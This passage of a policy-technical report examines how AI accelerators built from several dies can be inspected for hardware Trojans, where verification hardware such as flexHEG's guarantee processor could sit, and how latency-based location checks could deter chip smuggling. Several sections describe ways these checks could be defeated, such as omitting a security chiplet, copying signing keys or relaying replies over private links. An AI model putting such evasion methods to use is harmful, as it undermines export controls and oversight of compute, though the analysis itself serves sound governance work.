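A teardown gives more detail but destroys the accelerator. In a side-by-side package, a laboratory can remove the lid, separate the dies and photograph them under a microscope. Markings and circuit layout often identify the designer, and details of the manufacturing process can identify the foundry, as they did in TechInsights' teardown of Huawei's 910C. A hybrid-bonded stack has no solder to melt, so the laboratory usually has to grind away one die to reach the next. It must first record everything it needs from the upper die.

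Finding a small Trojan takes far more work than identifying a die. The laboratory has to remove the die's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. For an 800-square-millimetre die and pixels 10 nanometres wide, each layer needs 8 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels per second would take about nine days per layer, so fifteen layers would take more than four months, not counting preparation, repeated images or analysis. Several microscopes would shorten the work, but dividing a single layer of one die among them would require careful planning.

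The laboratory also needs a reference to compare the images with. Vashistha and colleagues say that a company buying chiplets normally has neither their layout files nor their test patterns, because the design house keeps these secret. In their view, only the design house can fully validate such a chiplet. A government inspector would have the same difficulty, and one who suspected the designer could not rely on that designer's layout file alone.

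The times and costs below are rough estimates for one package, not quoted prices. They exclude the cost of buying equipment, and a laboratory with a large contract could probably do the work for less.

| Method | Side-by-side package | Bonded stack | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple X-ray | Bumps, large wires, many added parts | Overlapping layers | Minutes | Tens to hundreds of dollars |
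| X-ray CT | Position and depth of parts | Number of layers and larger vertical wires, but rarely fine bonds | Hours, or days for many close-up scans | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Acoustic imaging | Die outlines, gaps and cracks | Some gaps, with weaker detail in lower layers | Minutes to hours | Hundreds of dollars |
| Teardown to identify dies | Every die, after separation | Every die, often by grinding through those above | Days to weeks | Thousands of dollars or more, plus the accelerator |
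| Teardown to search for Trojans | Circuits in the layers photographed | The same, with a greater risk of losing a layer | Months | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, plus the accelerator |

### How many packages to test

Since nobody can take apart every accelerator, an inspector has to choose a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of a large shipment has been altered. The chance that one randomly chosen package is normal is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* packages are all normal is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one altered package with confidence *c*, the inspector needs:

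*n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f)*

The result is rounded up to a whole package. The last column assumes that each accelerator costs $30,000 and leaves out the laboratory work.

| Fraction altered | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence | Value destroyed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $90 million |

A destructive test would ruin all 299 or 2,995 packages. The number is slightly lower for a smaller shipment. If 21 of 21,000 accelerators had been altered, an inspector would need to test about 2,800 instead of 2,995. If only one had been altered, the inspector would have to test 19,950 for a 95% chance of finding it.

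The formula also assumes that the test always detects an altered package. If a CT scan detects only half of the altered packages, the inspector has to replace *f* with *f* ÷ 2, and the sample for a 1% fraction rises from 299 to 598. The inspector must also choose the packages at random, because a manufacturer that selects the samples can leave out the altered ones.

Sampling is reasonable for finding a change that affects a whole production run, such as a different die from an unapproved supplier, but it is likely to miss a few accelerators that someone has altered for a particular customer. Electronic checks don't have this problem because an inspector can run them on every unit.

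### Identity, origin and added circuits

No single check lets an inspector fully determine whether a package contains the registered die, where that die came from, and whether someone has added a circuit to the package.

| Check | Identity | Origin | Absence of added circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and certificate | Strong for the die with the key, unless someone has extracted it | Shows who issued the certificate; the factory must come from records | Not established |
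| PUF | Strong for an enrolled die, if attackers cannot predict its responses | Only through the enrolment record | Not established by an ordinary PUF; InterPUF looks for altered interposer routes |
| H200 fingerprint | Promising for the compute die, but not yet reliable enough for a large registry | Only through the registration record | Not established |
| X-ray or acoustic imaging | Usually shows the type of package, not the individual unit | May match the style of a known packager | Can rule out large additions that would be visible in the scan |
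| Teardown | Can match a die to its record if it has a readable mark | Often reveals the designer and foundry | Possible for one package, given complete images and a trusted layout |

For a chip registry, identity matters most. An inspector could check every accelerator's keys and X-ray a sample of them for missing or additional dies. Teardowns would help in making the first reference images and investigating suspicious units. Added circuits matter more if a government relies on the accelerator to monitor its own use, because a hidden circuit could interfere with the monitoring hardware while every key still passed its test.

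## Where in the package can verification hardware sit, and who must trust it?

A government may want an accelerator to report on its own use, for example by proving that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. The accelerator needs verification hardware to do this, which measures what the other circuits do, checks it against rules and signs the result. Some designs could also stop the accelerator when its use breaks a rule. When a processor was a single die, its designer could put this hardware on the die or outside the package. Advanced packaging adds four more sites, and a different company may supply each one.

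### Six sites compared

Much of the published analysis concerns flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal for AI chips that can prove how their owners use them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers putting the verification hardware in a block on the compute die, a separate chiplet, the HBM or a component outside the package. The table adds the I/O die and the active interposer. The entries for those two sites are inferred from how packages are built, as are most of the answers about whether a compute die needs the part.

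Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. The table uses this range for most sites inside the package, although some could take longer.

| Site | Traffic it can observe | Who makes it | Can a compute die work without it? | Time for a design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security block on a compute die | Potentially everything on its own die | The accelerator's designer and foundry, such as NVIDIA and TSMC | There is no separate part to leave out | 1 to 4 years for hardware, less for firmware |
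| I/O die | In an MI300X, traffic between the compute dies and memory or the outside world | AMD and TSMC, for the MI300X | Not in an MI300X; Blackwell has no such die | Probably 1 to 4 years |
| Security chiplet | Only what the wiring routes through it or other dies report to it | Potentially any chip designer and foundry | Yes, unless the other dies require it | Probably 1 to 4 years, since the package must change too |
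| Active interposer | Traffic that crosses it between dies, often including memory traffic | A foundry or packager, possibly with an older factory | Yes, on another interposer with matching contacts | Probably at least 1 to 4 years |
| HBM base die | Reads and writes to its own stack | The memory maker, or a foundry working for it | Yes, with a compatible stack that lacks the hardware | Probably tied to a new generation of memory |
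| Processor outside the package | Network traffic, and memory if the accelerator allows access | Makers of network and server hardware | Yes, unless the accelerator's firmware requires it | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |

Verification hardware has the best access when it is a block on the compute die. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything on the GPU, including the circuits that control memory. If someone diverts a die before packaging, an on-die block goes with it, but a security chiplet or interposer does not. However, a block directly observes only the die it is on, so a Blackwell GPU would probably need one on each of its two compute dies.

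The I/O dies in AMD's MI300X are also well placed for verification hardware, because each could measure the traffic of the two compute dies above it without relying on them to report it. The four I/O dies would then have to combine their measurements, which AMD has not said they do. AMD designs both the I/O and compute dies, and TSMC makes both, so moving the hardware to the I/O dies would not add an independent supplier.

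Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising place for verification hardware because it holds the model being trained and every leading accelerator needs it. Few companies can make HBM, and the same verification design could work with several kinds of accelerator. However, each HBM base die handles only one memory stack, and a Blackwell accelerator has eight. Data that stays in a compute die's own caches never reaches the HBM. The HBM that Petrie and Aarne describe has little or no programmable computing ability, though memory makers are trying to add some.

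Outside the package, the main candidate for housing verification hardware is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects an accelerator to the data centre's network. Another is the server's management module, which already collects information such as power use. The module is easier to replace than the NIC, but the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so an attacker could more easily give it false readings.

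The fourth column matters most if the owner has a reason to avoid monitoring. A designer can make a separate part hard to omit by sending essential data through it. The designer could also make the compute die start only after it receives a signed message from the security part. That check would depend on a circuit in the compute die, so a government would still have to trust that die's designer and foundry.

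New hardware would also take years to replace older accelerators. Petrie and Aarne add a replacement period of 2.7 to 3.9 years to their design time, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in October 2026, accelerators with the new hardware would replace older ones in frontier AI development between mid-2030 and late 2034.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. CNAS gives a similar estimate for development, expecting leading firms to need 18 months to four years of technical work, not counting the time to replace older accelerators. The module would let a chip run only if it had current firmware and, where required, a valid operating licence. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand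 a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

### Checking traffic in an active interposer

In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to build a secure system from chiplets that the buyer does not trust. Their design puts the security circuits in an active interposer and sends all communication between chiplets through it. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) develops the design further and tests it in more detail.

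Their threat model assumes that a buyer purchases fast chiplets on the open market and that these already contain Trojans or run malicious software. A chiplet might try to:

- read data meant for another chiplet;
- pose as another chiplet;
- change or divert data travelling between two others, or place itself between them;
- read or change shared memory without permission.

The buyer must trust the company that makes the interposer and the one that assembles the package. The interposer can use an older manufacturing process, so the buyer is more likely to find a factory it trusts. The threat model excludes attacks that stay inside one chiplet, leaks through signals such as power use, and physical attacks by the user.

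The test design has 64 small Arm processor cores in four chiplets, plus four memory chiplets. Each request to use the shared memory goes through these steps:

1. A core asks to read or write at a certain memory address.
2. The interposer attaches an identity to the request. The identity depends on where the core's connection enters the interposer, so a chiplet cannot choose a false one.
3. A circuit called a transaction monitor, placed in front of each memory chiplet, checks whether any rule allows that core to read or write at that address.
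4. For a write, the monitor also checks the data against a list of values that the core may not store there, such as a secret key.
5. If the request passes, the monitor forwards it to memory. Otherwise it drops the request, returns a general error message and alerts a trusted core in the interposer.

A request that matches no rule is refused. Each address rule contains a core's identity, a 32-bit address, a 32-bit mask and the permitted type of access. The mask turns one address into a range:

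*start = address AND NOT mask; end = address OR mask*

These operations work on individual bits and need very little circuitry. In one simulation, several cores shared a calculation and stored their results in neighbouring parts of memory. When core 2 tried to overwrite core 1's result, the monitor blocked the write because no rule gave core 2 access to that location.

The two papers report very different delays. Delay here is the time the slowest signal path takes, which limits the clock speed. The percentages in the middle column are calculated from the 2019 results.

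| Increase over a version without the security features | 2019, 65 nm interposer | 2019, 90 nm interposer | 2020, 90 nm interposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20.2% | 63.5% | 1.13% |
| Power | 14.1% | 29.7% | 12.95% |

The middle column includes the overhead of using an older process, because the version without security features had a 65-nanometre interposer. In 2020, both versions had a 90-nanometre interposer, so the last column is a better measure of the security features alone. The security features did not enlarge the interposer, whose size depends on the chiplets above it. Each monitor could hold 16 address rules and 16 data rules, and doubling these numbers roughly doubled most of the overhead.

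These percentages are a poor guide to the overhead in an AI accelerator. The secure test system used about 0.3 watts and had 4 megabytes of shared memory, while a Blackwell B200 can use 1,200 watts. A delay of 9.83 nanoseconds limits the clock speed to about 102 megahertz. At that speed, if each of the four monitors checked one 32-bit word per clock cycle, together they could handle about 1.6 gigabytes per second, while an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory. All the results also come from design software and simulation, not a manufactured chip.

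How much traffic an interposer could check depends on the package. When compute dies and HBM sit side by side on a full silicon interposer, the data between them crosses the interposer. In an MI300X, data can pass vertically between a compute die and the I/O die beneath it without reaching the interposer. In CoWoS-L, a silicon bridge with security circuits could check only the connection it carries. Nabeel and colleagues suggest saving money by confining the active circuits to one small chip, similar to Intel's EMIB bridge.

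The threat model is a larger obstacle. Nabeel and colleagues want to protect a trusted user, such as a government agency that buys chiplets on the open market, from untrusted suppliers. A government enforcing export controls has to worry about the accelerator's owner, who may have the device for years. Their design's memory rules also check only who uses which part of memory, not what the calculation is for. A forbidden training run could consist entirely of permitted reads and writes, so an AI accelerator would need further hardware to interpret them.

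### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, meant to let rival governments verify each other's AI development without seeing the models. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and a secure enclosure around the chip and the processor would detect or respond to tampering.

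The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work locally and reports only the conclusion. For example, if three accelerators contribute to a model, each guarantee processor signs a record of how many calculations its accelerator performed, and the system adds up the records. The developer can then prove that the total was below a limit without revealing the exact number or the model.

The guarantee processor also needs to check that these records are true. In the most ambitious version, the accelerator's software declares each operation and the part of memory it will change. The guarantee processor reads some of the data, repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to check one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). They count 192 SMs in a Blackwell, so the processor would need about 1/192 of the GPU's computing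 power. Alpay and Alpay counted 148 SMs in a B200, which would make the share 1/148, still less than 1%.

The processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and protected storage for its keys. It must also accept changes to its rules only when enough of the agreed parties, for example three out of five governments, have signed them. If the accelerator is only reporting on its use, the owner can decide whether to install an update, because the signed report identifies the rules in force. The device could make updates compulsory by requiring a licence that expires every few months.

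### The interlock

A guarantee processor that only receives reports from an accelerator can be given false ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the main path for data entering and leaving the accelerator. If no other path exists, the interlock can measure all of that traffic and block it if necessary. The accelerator can be treated as a black box, so its designer has to reveal less about how it works.

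Petrie and Aarne give four possible places for an interlock: on the accelerator die, in a nearby chiplet, in the HBM, or in a separate component that relays network traffic. The closer it is to the compute circuits, the more data it must handle. They estimate the cost of encrypting this data at about 75 operations per byte:

*share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second*

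An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. The first three results below are from Petrie and Aarne, and the last comes from applying their formula to the connection between Blackwell's compute dies.

| Data path | Data rate | Computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% of an H100 |
| H100 to other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection | 900 GB/s | 3% of an H100 |
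| H100 to its HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% of an H100 |
| Between the two dies of a Blackwell | 10,000 GB/s | 38% of an H100 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might need less power and space. A simpler interlock could read the data as it passes and leave the encryption to other hardware.

Encryption would let the guarantee processors control which accelerators work together:

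1. The developer declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor finds the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority for the keys and permission to use them.
4. It creates a random session key for the data it will send.
5. It encrypts this session key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
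6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can then read the data.

An accelerator not on the approved list would receive only unreadable data. The third step could also give an international body a record of every cluster before that cluster starts work. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, which is efficient, but one compromised recipient could expose what that sender transmits to the others.

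Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the NIC, because third parties could modify or replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already uses NICs it designed to separate customers' workloads, and it is putting its own NICs in its NVL72 racks. But large cloud companies have built their networks around such hardware, and replacing it would be expensive.

A NIC interlock would also miss most of the traffic between the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack, because they exchange data through switches inside the rack. Even one rack is well above the threshold of 16 H100s in the 2025 draft treaty. The NIC could read the GPUs' memory directly, but the data would pass through other components that might alter it. Putting guarantee hardware in the rack's switches as well would help, but it would add another component to develop and inspect.

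### FlexHEG's cost and timetable

Petrie and Aarne propose a $10 million to $100 million research programme to develop a NIC-based interlock, a tamper-evident enclosure and automatic checks of AI workloads.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Study existing processors | 2 to 4 person-years |
| Design an open-source guarantee processor | 10 to 40 person-years |
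| Record and verify the accelerator's calculations | About 24 person-years |
| Check basic rules automatically | 4 person-years |
| Explore more advanced rules | 10 person-years or more |

The total is at least 42 person-years with only basic rules, or 92 or more at the upper end with advanced rules. Combining the parts and testing the complete system would take more work.

If the parts are easy to integrate, Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years. If integration proves hard, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the hardware into new products. They want flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 because many data centres are due to be built between 2025 and 2030. Their report appeared in April 2025, so even an immediate start would have met that goal only at the fast end of the two-to-four-year estimate.

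As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1% to 2% acceptable in normal circumstances. They suggest 5% if regulations require the hardware and 20% if it has high-level support. These figures are judgements about what developers would tolerate, not estimates of flexHEG's price.

### Trust when the dies have different suppliers

A government will believe a signed report only if it trusts the designers of the verification hardware, the factory that made it and the company that packaged it. It also needs to know that the signing key belongs to the approved device. When the hardware is on an NVIDIA compute die, NVIDIA and TSMC control most of these steps. The United States might accept this, but China could reasonably worry about hidden American control.

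If the guarantee processor is a separate chiplet, it can come from a different supplier than the compute dies. It can also be much slower than they are, so an older factory that both sides accept could make it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and starting from existing open-source security processors such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both sides could monitor production together and disassemble some finished parts to compare them with the published design.

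An older and smaller die is much easier to inspect in this way. The active interposer in the 2020 test covers about 6.2 square millimetres. An electron microscope that records 10 million 30-nanometre pixels per second would photograph one layer in about 12 minutes, compared with the earlier estimate of nine days per layer for an 800-square-millimetre advanced die. A 2,700-square-millimetre active interposer would lose much of this advantage, because each layer would take about three and a half days even with the larger pixels.

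Using several suppliers can also reduce the need to trust any one of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all three and accepting the majority result. A single altered processor could not approve a false report, although it might disrupt the accelerator. For the keys, each party that monitors production could publish its own list of approved devices, and outsiders could check that the lists match.

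The verification hardware could also be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Vashistha and colleagues suggest putting one in an active interposer or adding it as a separate die. An untrusted factory could make the FPGA and a trusted facility would configure it later, so the factory would know less about the final security circuits. Someone would still have to check that the FPGA had no unwanted additions.

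None of these measures makes the other dies trustworthy. A foundry needs a die's complete layout to manufacture it. Vashistha and colleagues warn that a dishonest foundry could use this access to add a Trojan. An altered compute die might leave some of its work out of the records it sends to a security chiplet, so the chiplet could produce a misleading report even if it correctly signed everything it received.

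An interlock reduces this problem because data has to pass through it, but it cannot observe calculations that stay inside a compute die. Checking a sample of results can show that the declared work was done correctly, but not that the die did no undeclared work. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the records with independent measurements such as power use, which are hard to falsify without physical changes. A large undeclared calculation should use noticeably more power, but a small hidden circuit might not.

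The interposer and final assembly raise similar concerns. When one outside company makes the interposer and assembles the package, Vashistha and colleagues expect it to understand the whole package better and to be able to make alterations that are harder to find. TSMC does both for many accelerators. TSMC or another packager would therefore still handle a trusted chiplet from another factory before anyone could use it.

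Security circuits can still be exposed to neighbouring dies when they sit on a die of their own. Vashistha and colleagues note that a malicious die can measure the heat, power use and electromagnetic signals of the dies next to it much more precisely than a chip elsewhere on the board could. A security chiplet therefore needs protection from the dies beside it as well as from the accelerator's owner.

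### Is a separate chiplet worth the trouble?

Petrie and Aarne favour a dedicated guarantee processor because it can be small and simple, and its designer can publish every detail without revealing an accelerator maker's secrets. They leave open whether it should be a chiplet, part of another die or an external device. A separate part also has the advantage that different accelerators could use it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that verification methods must adapt to many chip designs and ways of connecting them. If NVIDIA and AMD used the same security chiplet, inspectors would need to examine only one design, but both companies would first have to provide a compatible connection.

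In a 2019 paper, Nabeel and colleagues described a security chiplet on a passive interposer as an alternative to their own design that might limit data rates. In a 2020 paper, they argued against it because all communication would have to pass through one or a few security chiplets, which would slow the system. They added that the buyer would need trusted factories for both the chiplet and the interposer, which might remove the financial advantage of using cheap commercial parts for the rest.

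The first objection applies mainly to a chiplet that inspects every transfer. One that only stores keys, signs reports and checks samples could use a much slower connection, but it would depend more on which data the other dies send it. The second objection is weaker for a $30,000 accelerator than for a cheap processor, because the security chiplet would be a smaller share of the price.

Adding another die can also reduce the packaging yield. If fitting the chiplet ruined 0.5% of packages, the manufacturer in the earlier example would lose 105 of its 21,000 accelerators. At $30,000 each, that is $3.15 million, or about $150 per accelerator across the batch. The actual loss would depend on the packaging process, and the manufacturer could reduce it by testing the chiplets before packaging.

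Each connection to the chiplet also needs protection. Vashistha and colleagues note that wires between dies are generally easier to reach than wires inside one. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument for on-die hardware, since signals that stay on the die are harder to change. They add that spreading security circuits throughout a die makes them hard for outsiders to audit. Their compromise is a clearly separated block on the compute die, with a published design.

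The strongest reason to put the verification block on the compute die is that nobody can then leave it out during packaging. A packager could omit a separate security chiplet, or a smuggler could assemble diverted dies without one. The sampling and imaging methods described earlier might reveal a missing chiplet in an official product, but not in packages that inspectors never see.

Splitting the verification hardware between the compute die and a security chiplet seems better than putting it all in either one. The compute die could contain a small block that will not run without the chiplet, while the chiplet stores the rules and signs the reports. Inspectors could then study the chiplet in detail and concentrate on a much smaller part of the compute die. They would still need to trust that the foundry had not added a way around the block. This arrangement is an inference from the arguments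 for each site and would need a new accelerator design.

### What exists in late 2026

The sites differ greatly in how close they are to practical use. Security blocks on compute dies are already in products such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and programmable NICs and server management modules are also on sale. None of these is a complete guarantee processor, because a signed temperature reading or a protected network connection does not show that a training run followed an agreed rule.

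| Site | Hardware in products | Verification of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Security blocks and attestation | Proposed as an extension of existing features |
| I/O die | Used in the MI300X | Inferred here as a possible site |
| Security chiplet | Chiplets are common, but the sources name no accelerator with a separate guarantee chiplet | Proposed on paper |
| Active interposer | Demonstrated in other chips | Memory-access rules simulated by Nabeel and colleagues; AI rules not tested |
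| HBM base die | Present in every HBM stack | Proposed on paper |
| Outside the package | Programmable NICs and management modules | A flexHEG prototype measures power; the NIC interlock is a proposal |

The power-measuring prototype avoids most packaging problems because it requires no changes to the accelerator. It can provide evidence about what type of work the accelerator is doing, but it cannot read the data or control where the data goes. The quickest improvement would probably be new firmware for processors already on the die or in the NIC. Those processors normally accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so a government that wanted this option would need the manufacturer's cooperation and would have to trust its signing key.

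## What does location verification prove about an accelerator made of several dies?

Checking where an accelerator is takes simpler hardware than checking what it computes. The accelerator needs a signing key and an internet connection, and many units in data centres already have both. Location verification is therefore much closer to use than flexHEG's guarantee processor. In December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

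### From reply time to distance

The most promising method measures how long an accelerator takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer cannot have come from far away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, would set up a network of "landmarks", which are trusted servers at known places. Combined with the signed challenges used in attestation, a check would work like this:

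1. The accelerator connects to a landmark and identifies itself with the certificate it received during manufacture.
2. That landmark gives the accelerator's network address to other landmarks near its claimed location.
3. Each landmark sends a random number and starts a clock.
4. The accelerator signs the number and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. Each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because a busy network can only lengthen a round trip.
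6. The landmarks convert their times into distances and work out the area where the accelerator must be.

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so the limit is:

*maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the accelerator is at most about 100 kilometres from the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 20 milliseconds cannot have come from Hainan. Mainland China is harder to rule out from Taiwan, because the strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. A landmark on that part of Taiwan's coast would need a reply in less than 1.3 milliseconds.

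A slow reply doesn't prove that an accelerator is far away, because network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby one. The proposal would therefore flag a unit only after suspicious readings had continued for hours or days.

Internet cables rarely run in a straight line, so the formula usually overstates the distance. Landmarks can get a closer estimate by timing messages to one another over known distances. The results give a curve showing the maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements below it. But an attacker with a straighter private cable could reply from farther away than the curve allows. Suppose a 10-millisecond reply over ordinary routes rarely comes from more than 600 kilometres away. Over a direct fibre it could come from 1,000 kilometres, and over a radio link, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, from about 1,500. *Location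 Verification for AI Chips* considers attacks with private fibre or satellite links possible but expensive, and suggests examining the network path for signs of them.

### Which die answers?

Splitting an accelerator into several dies has almost no effect on the measurement. If crossing between dies to reach the key adds 10 nanoseconds to the message's round trip, the calculated distance grows by one metre. The 30 extra clock cycles that Alpay and Alpay measured between the two halves of a B200 would take about 15 nanoseconds at 2 gigahertz, which would add about 1.5 metres.

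The time taken to sign could cause a much larger error. An accelerator that took 10 milliseconds to sign would appear to be up to 1,000 kilometres away even if it stood beside the landmark. The landmark could subtract the shortest time that accelerator model needs to sign. But someone who had copied the key to a faster processor could then use the time saved to answer from farther away.

A signed reply locates only the circuit that signed it, so what location verification proves depends on which die holds the key. Because the published proposals treat an accelerator as one object, the following conclusions about its other dies are inferences from how packages are built.

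An H100 has only one compute die, and if the signing key is on that die, anyone who moves the computing power also has to move the key. In a package with several dies, what location verification proves about the compute dies depends on how firmly they are bound to the die that signs.

| Where the key is | What a fast reply locates | How the computing power could be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The only compute die | All the compute circuits | Someone has copied the key |
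| One of two compute dies | That die, and the other if the package is intact | Someone has separated the dies and made the second run without the first |
| An I/O die | The I/O die, and the compute dies if the package is intact | Someone has moved the compute dies to another I/O die that works with them |
| A security chiplet | The chiplet | Someone has removed or omitted the chiplet, and the compute dies run without it |
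| A network card or management module | The card or module | Someone has put it in a different server |

A separate security chiplet creates the greatest risk inside the package. If a smuggler removed the chiplets from 1,000 accelerators, mounted them on cheap boards in Malaysia and ran the accelerators in China, every challenge would get a prompt and genuine signature from Malaysia. Removing a chiplet without damaging the package would take a skilled laboratory, but a dishonest packager could leave the chiplet out and sell it separately. Compute dies that need a security chiplet to start would prevent this only if they required the specific one registered with them.

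A designer could instead give every compute die its own key. A fast reply from each die would show that they are all near the landmark, though not that they are in the same package. This may be enough for export controls, since the main concern is which country each die is in. Authentication between the dies would matter more to a government that also wanted to know whether the accelerator was intact.

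The server's CPU causes a similar problem. *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that most GPUs cannot run the network protocol, so the CPU runs it and passes on the GPU's signed messages. The GPU therefore has to sign each message that the landmark times. If it signed only once, at the start of the connection, and the CPU answered the later messages, the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU, and the GPU could be in another country.

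Closer packaging may help here. According to the proposal, putting a CPU and GPU together in one product limits the distance between them. By that reasoning, AMD's MI300A is a good candidate because its CPU and GPU dies share a package. But the owner could connect a second CPU elsewhere, so the GPU's signature would still be necessary.

A die that leaves the supply chain before it receives a key, as the Sophgo dies presumably did, never responds to a landmark. Installing the key earlier, at the wafer test, would help only if a register also listed the die. Otherwise, nobody would know to expect a response from it or notice that none came.

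### The smuggling of finished servers

Location checks are better suited to finished servers whose accelerators already have keys and a declared destination. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports one such case, in which US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 for allegedly sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers using documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

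Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how GPUs are usually smuggled into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the GPUs into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone investigates, the shell company may have disappeared.

A landmark near Kuala Lumpur could expose such a shipment. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, while one from Kuala Lumpur would normally take only a few. If the smuggler blocked the messages, the missing replies would still give the exporter a reason to ask the Malaysian buyer where the servers were.

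Nobody knows how common this smuggling is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates rely on statistical models because prosecutors and journalists have uncovered only just over ten schemes, and the undetected share could be large.

Trade records give a much smaller minimum. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published an analysis of three routes into China: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and complex company ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* puts the value of the GPUs that C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025 at $13.4 million. That would buy about 450 accelerators at $30,000 each, but C4ADS counted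 only shipments whose records named the chip.

Some of these chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants made the trip plausible, and some of those continued to Hong Kong. Such journeys look normal in a long supply chain. Delay measurements would not reveal them, because the accelerators were not yet running in a data centre.

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States and Singapore are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had counted every one of its GPUs there. Even an accurate count doesn't show where the GPUs are a month later, so repeated remote checks are meant to provide that information.

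### Tests and simulations

There is little direct evidence from AI accelerators. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, with rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no error rate. The demonstration shows that the method can run on existing chips, but not how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

Better accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary internet nodes. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located nodes in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450 landmarks. The European figure is a median, so half of the errors were larger. An error of 100 kilometres could place a chip in northern Vietnam on the wrong side of the Chinese border, though it would hardly matter for a chip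 in Singapore.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the delay method with its alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, told Tavenner that they had considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several electronic ways of locating a chip. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria.

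The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements did. This is strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on one particular price, but the result comes from a model, since nobody has run either system at this scale. Feldgoise also said that delay measurements have "serious limitations", and CSET recommends supplementing them with a small number of inspections. An inspector can open a server and see whether the accelerators are still inside, which would expose a smuggler who had left only the signing parts behind.

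### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that reports where its GPUs are. Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and released generally in May 2026, is mainly a tool for managing data centres. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on their servers. According to NVIDIA (2026), it sends readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors to a cloud service, and can also check that the GPU's firmware is genuine. The company publishes the agent's code so that customers can examine it.

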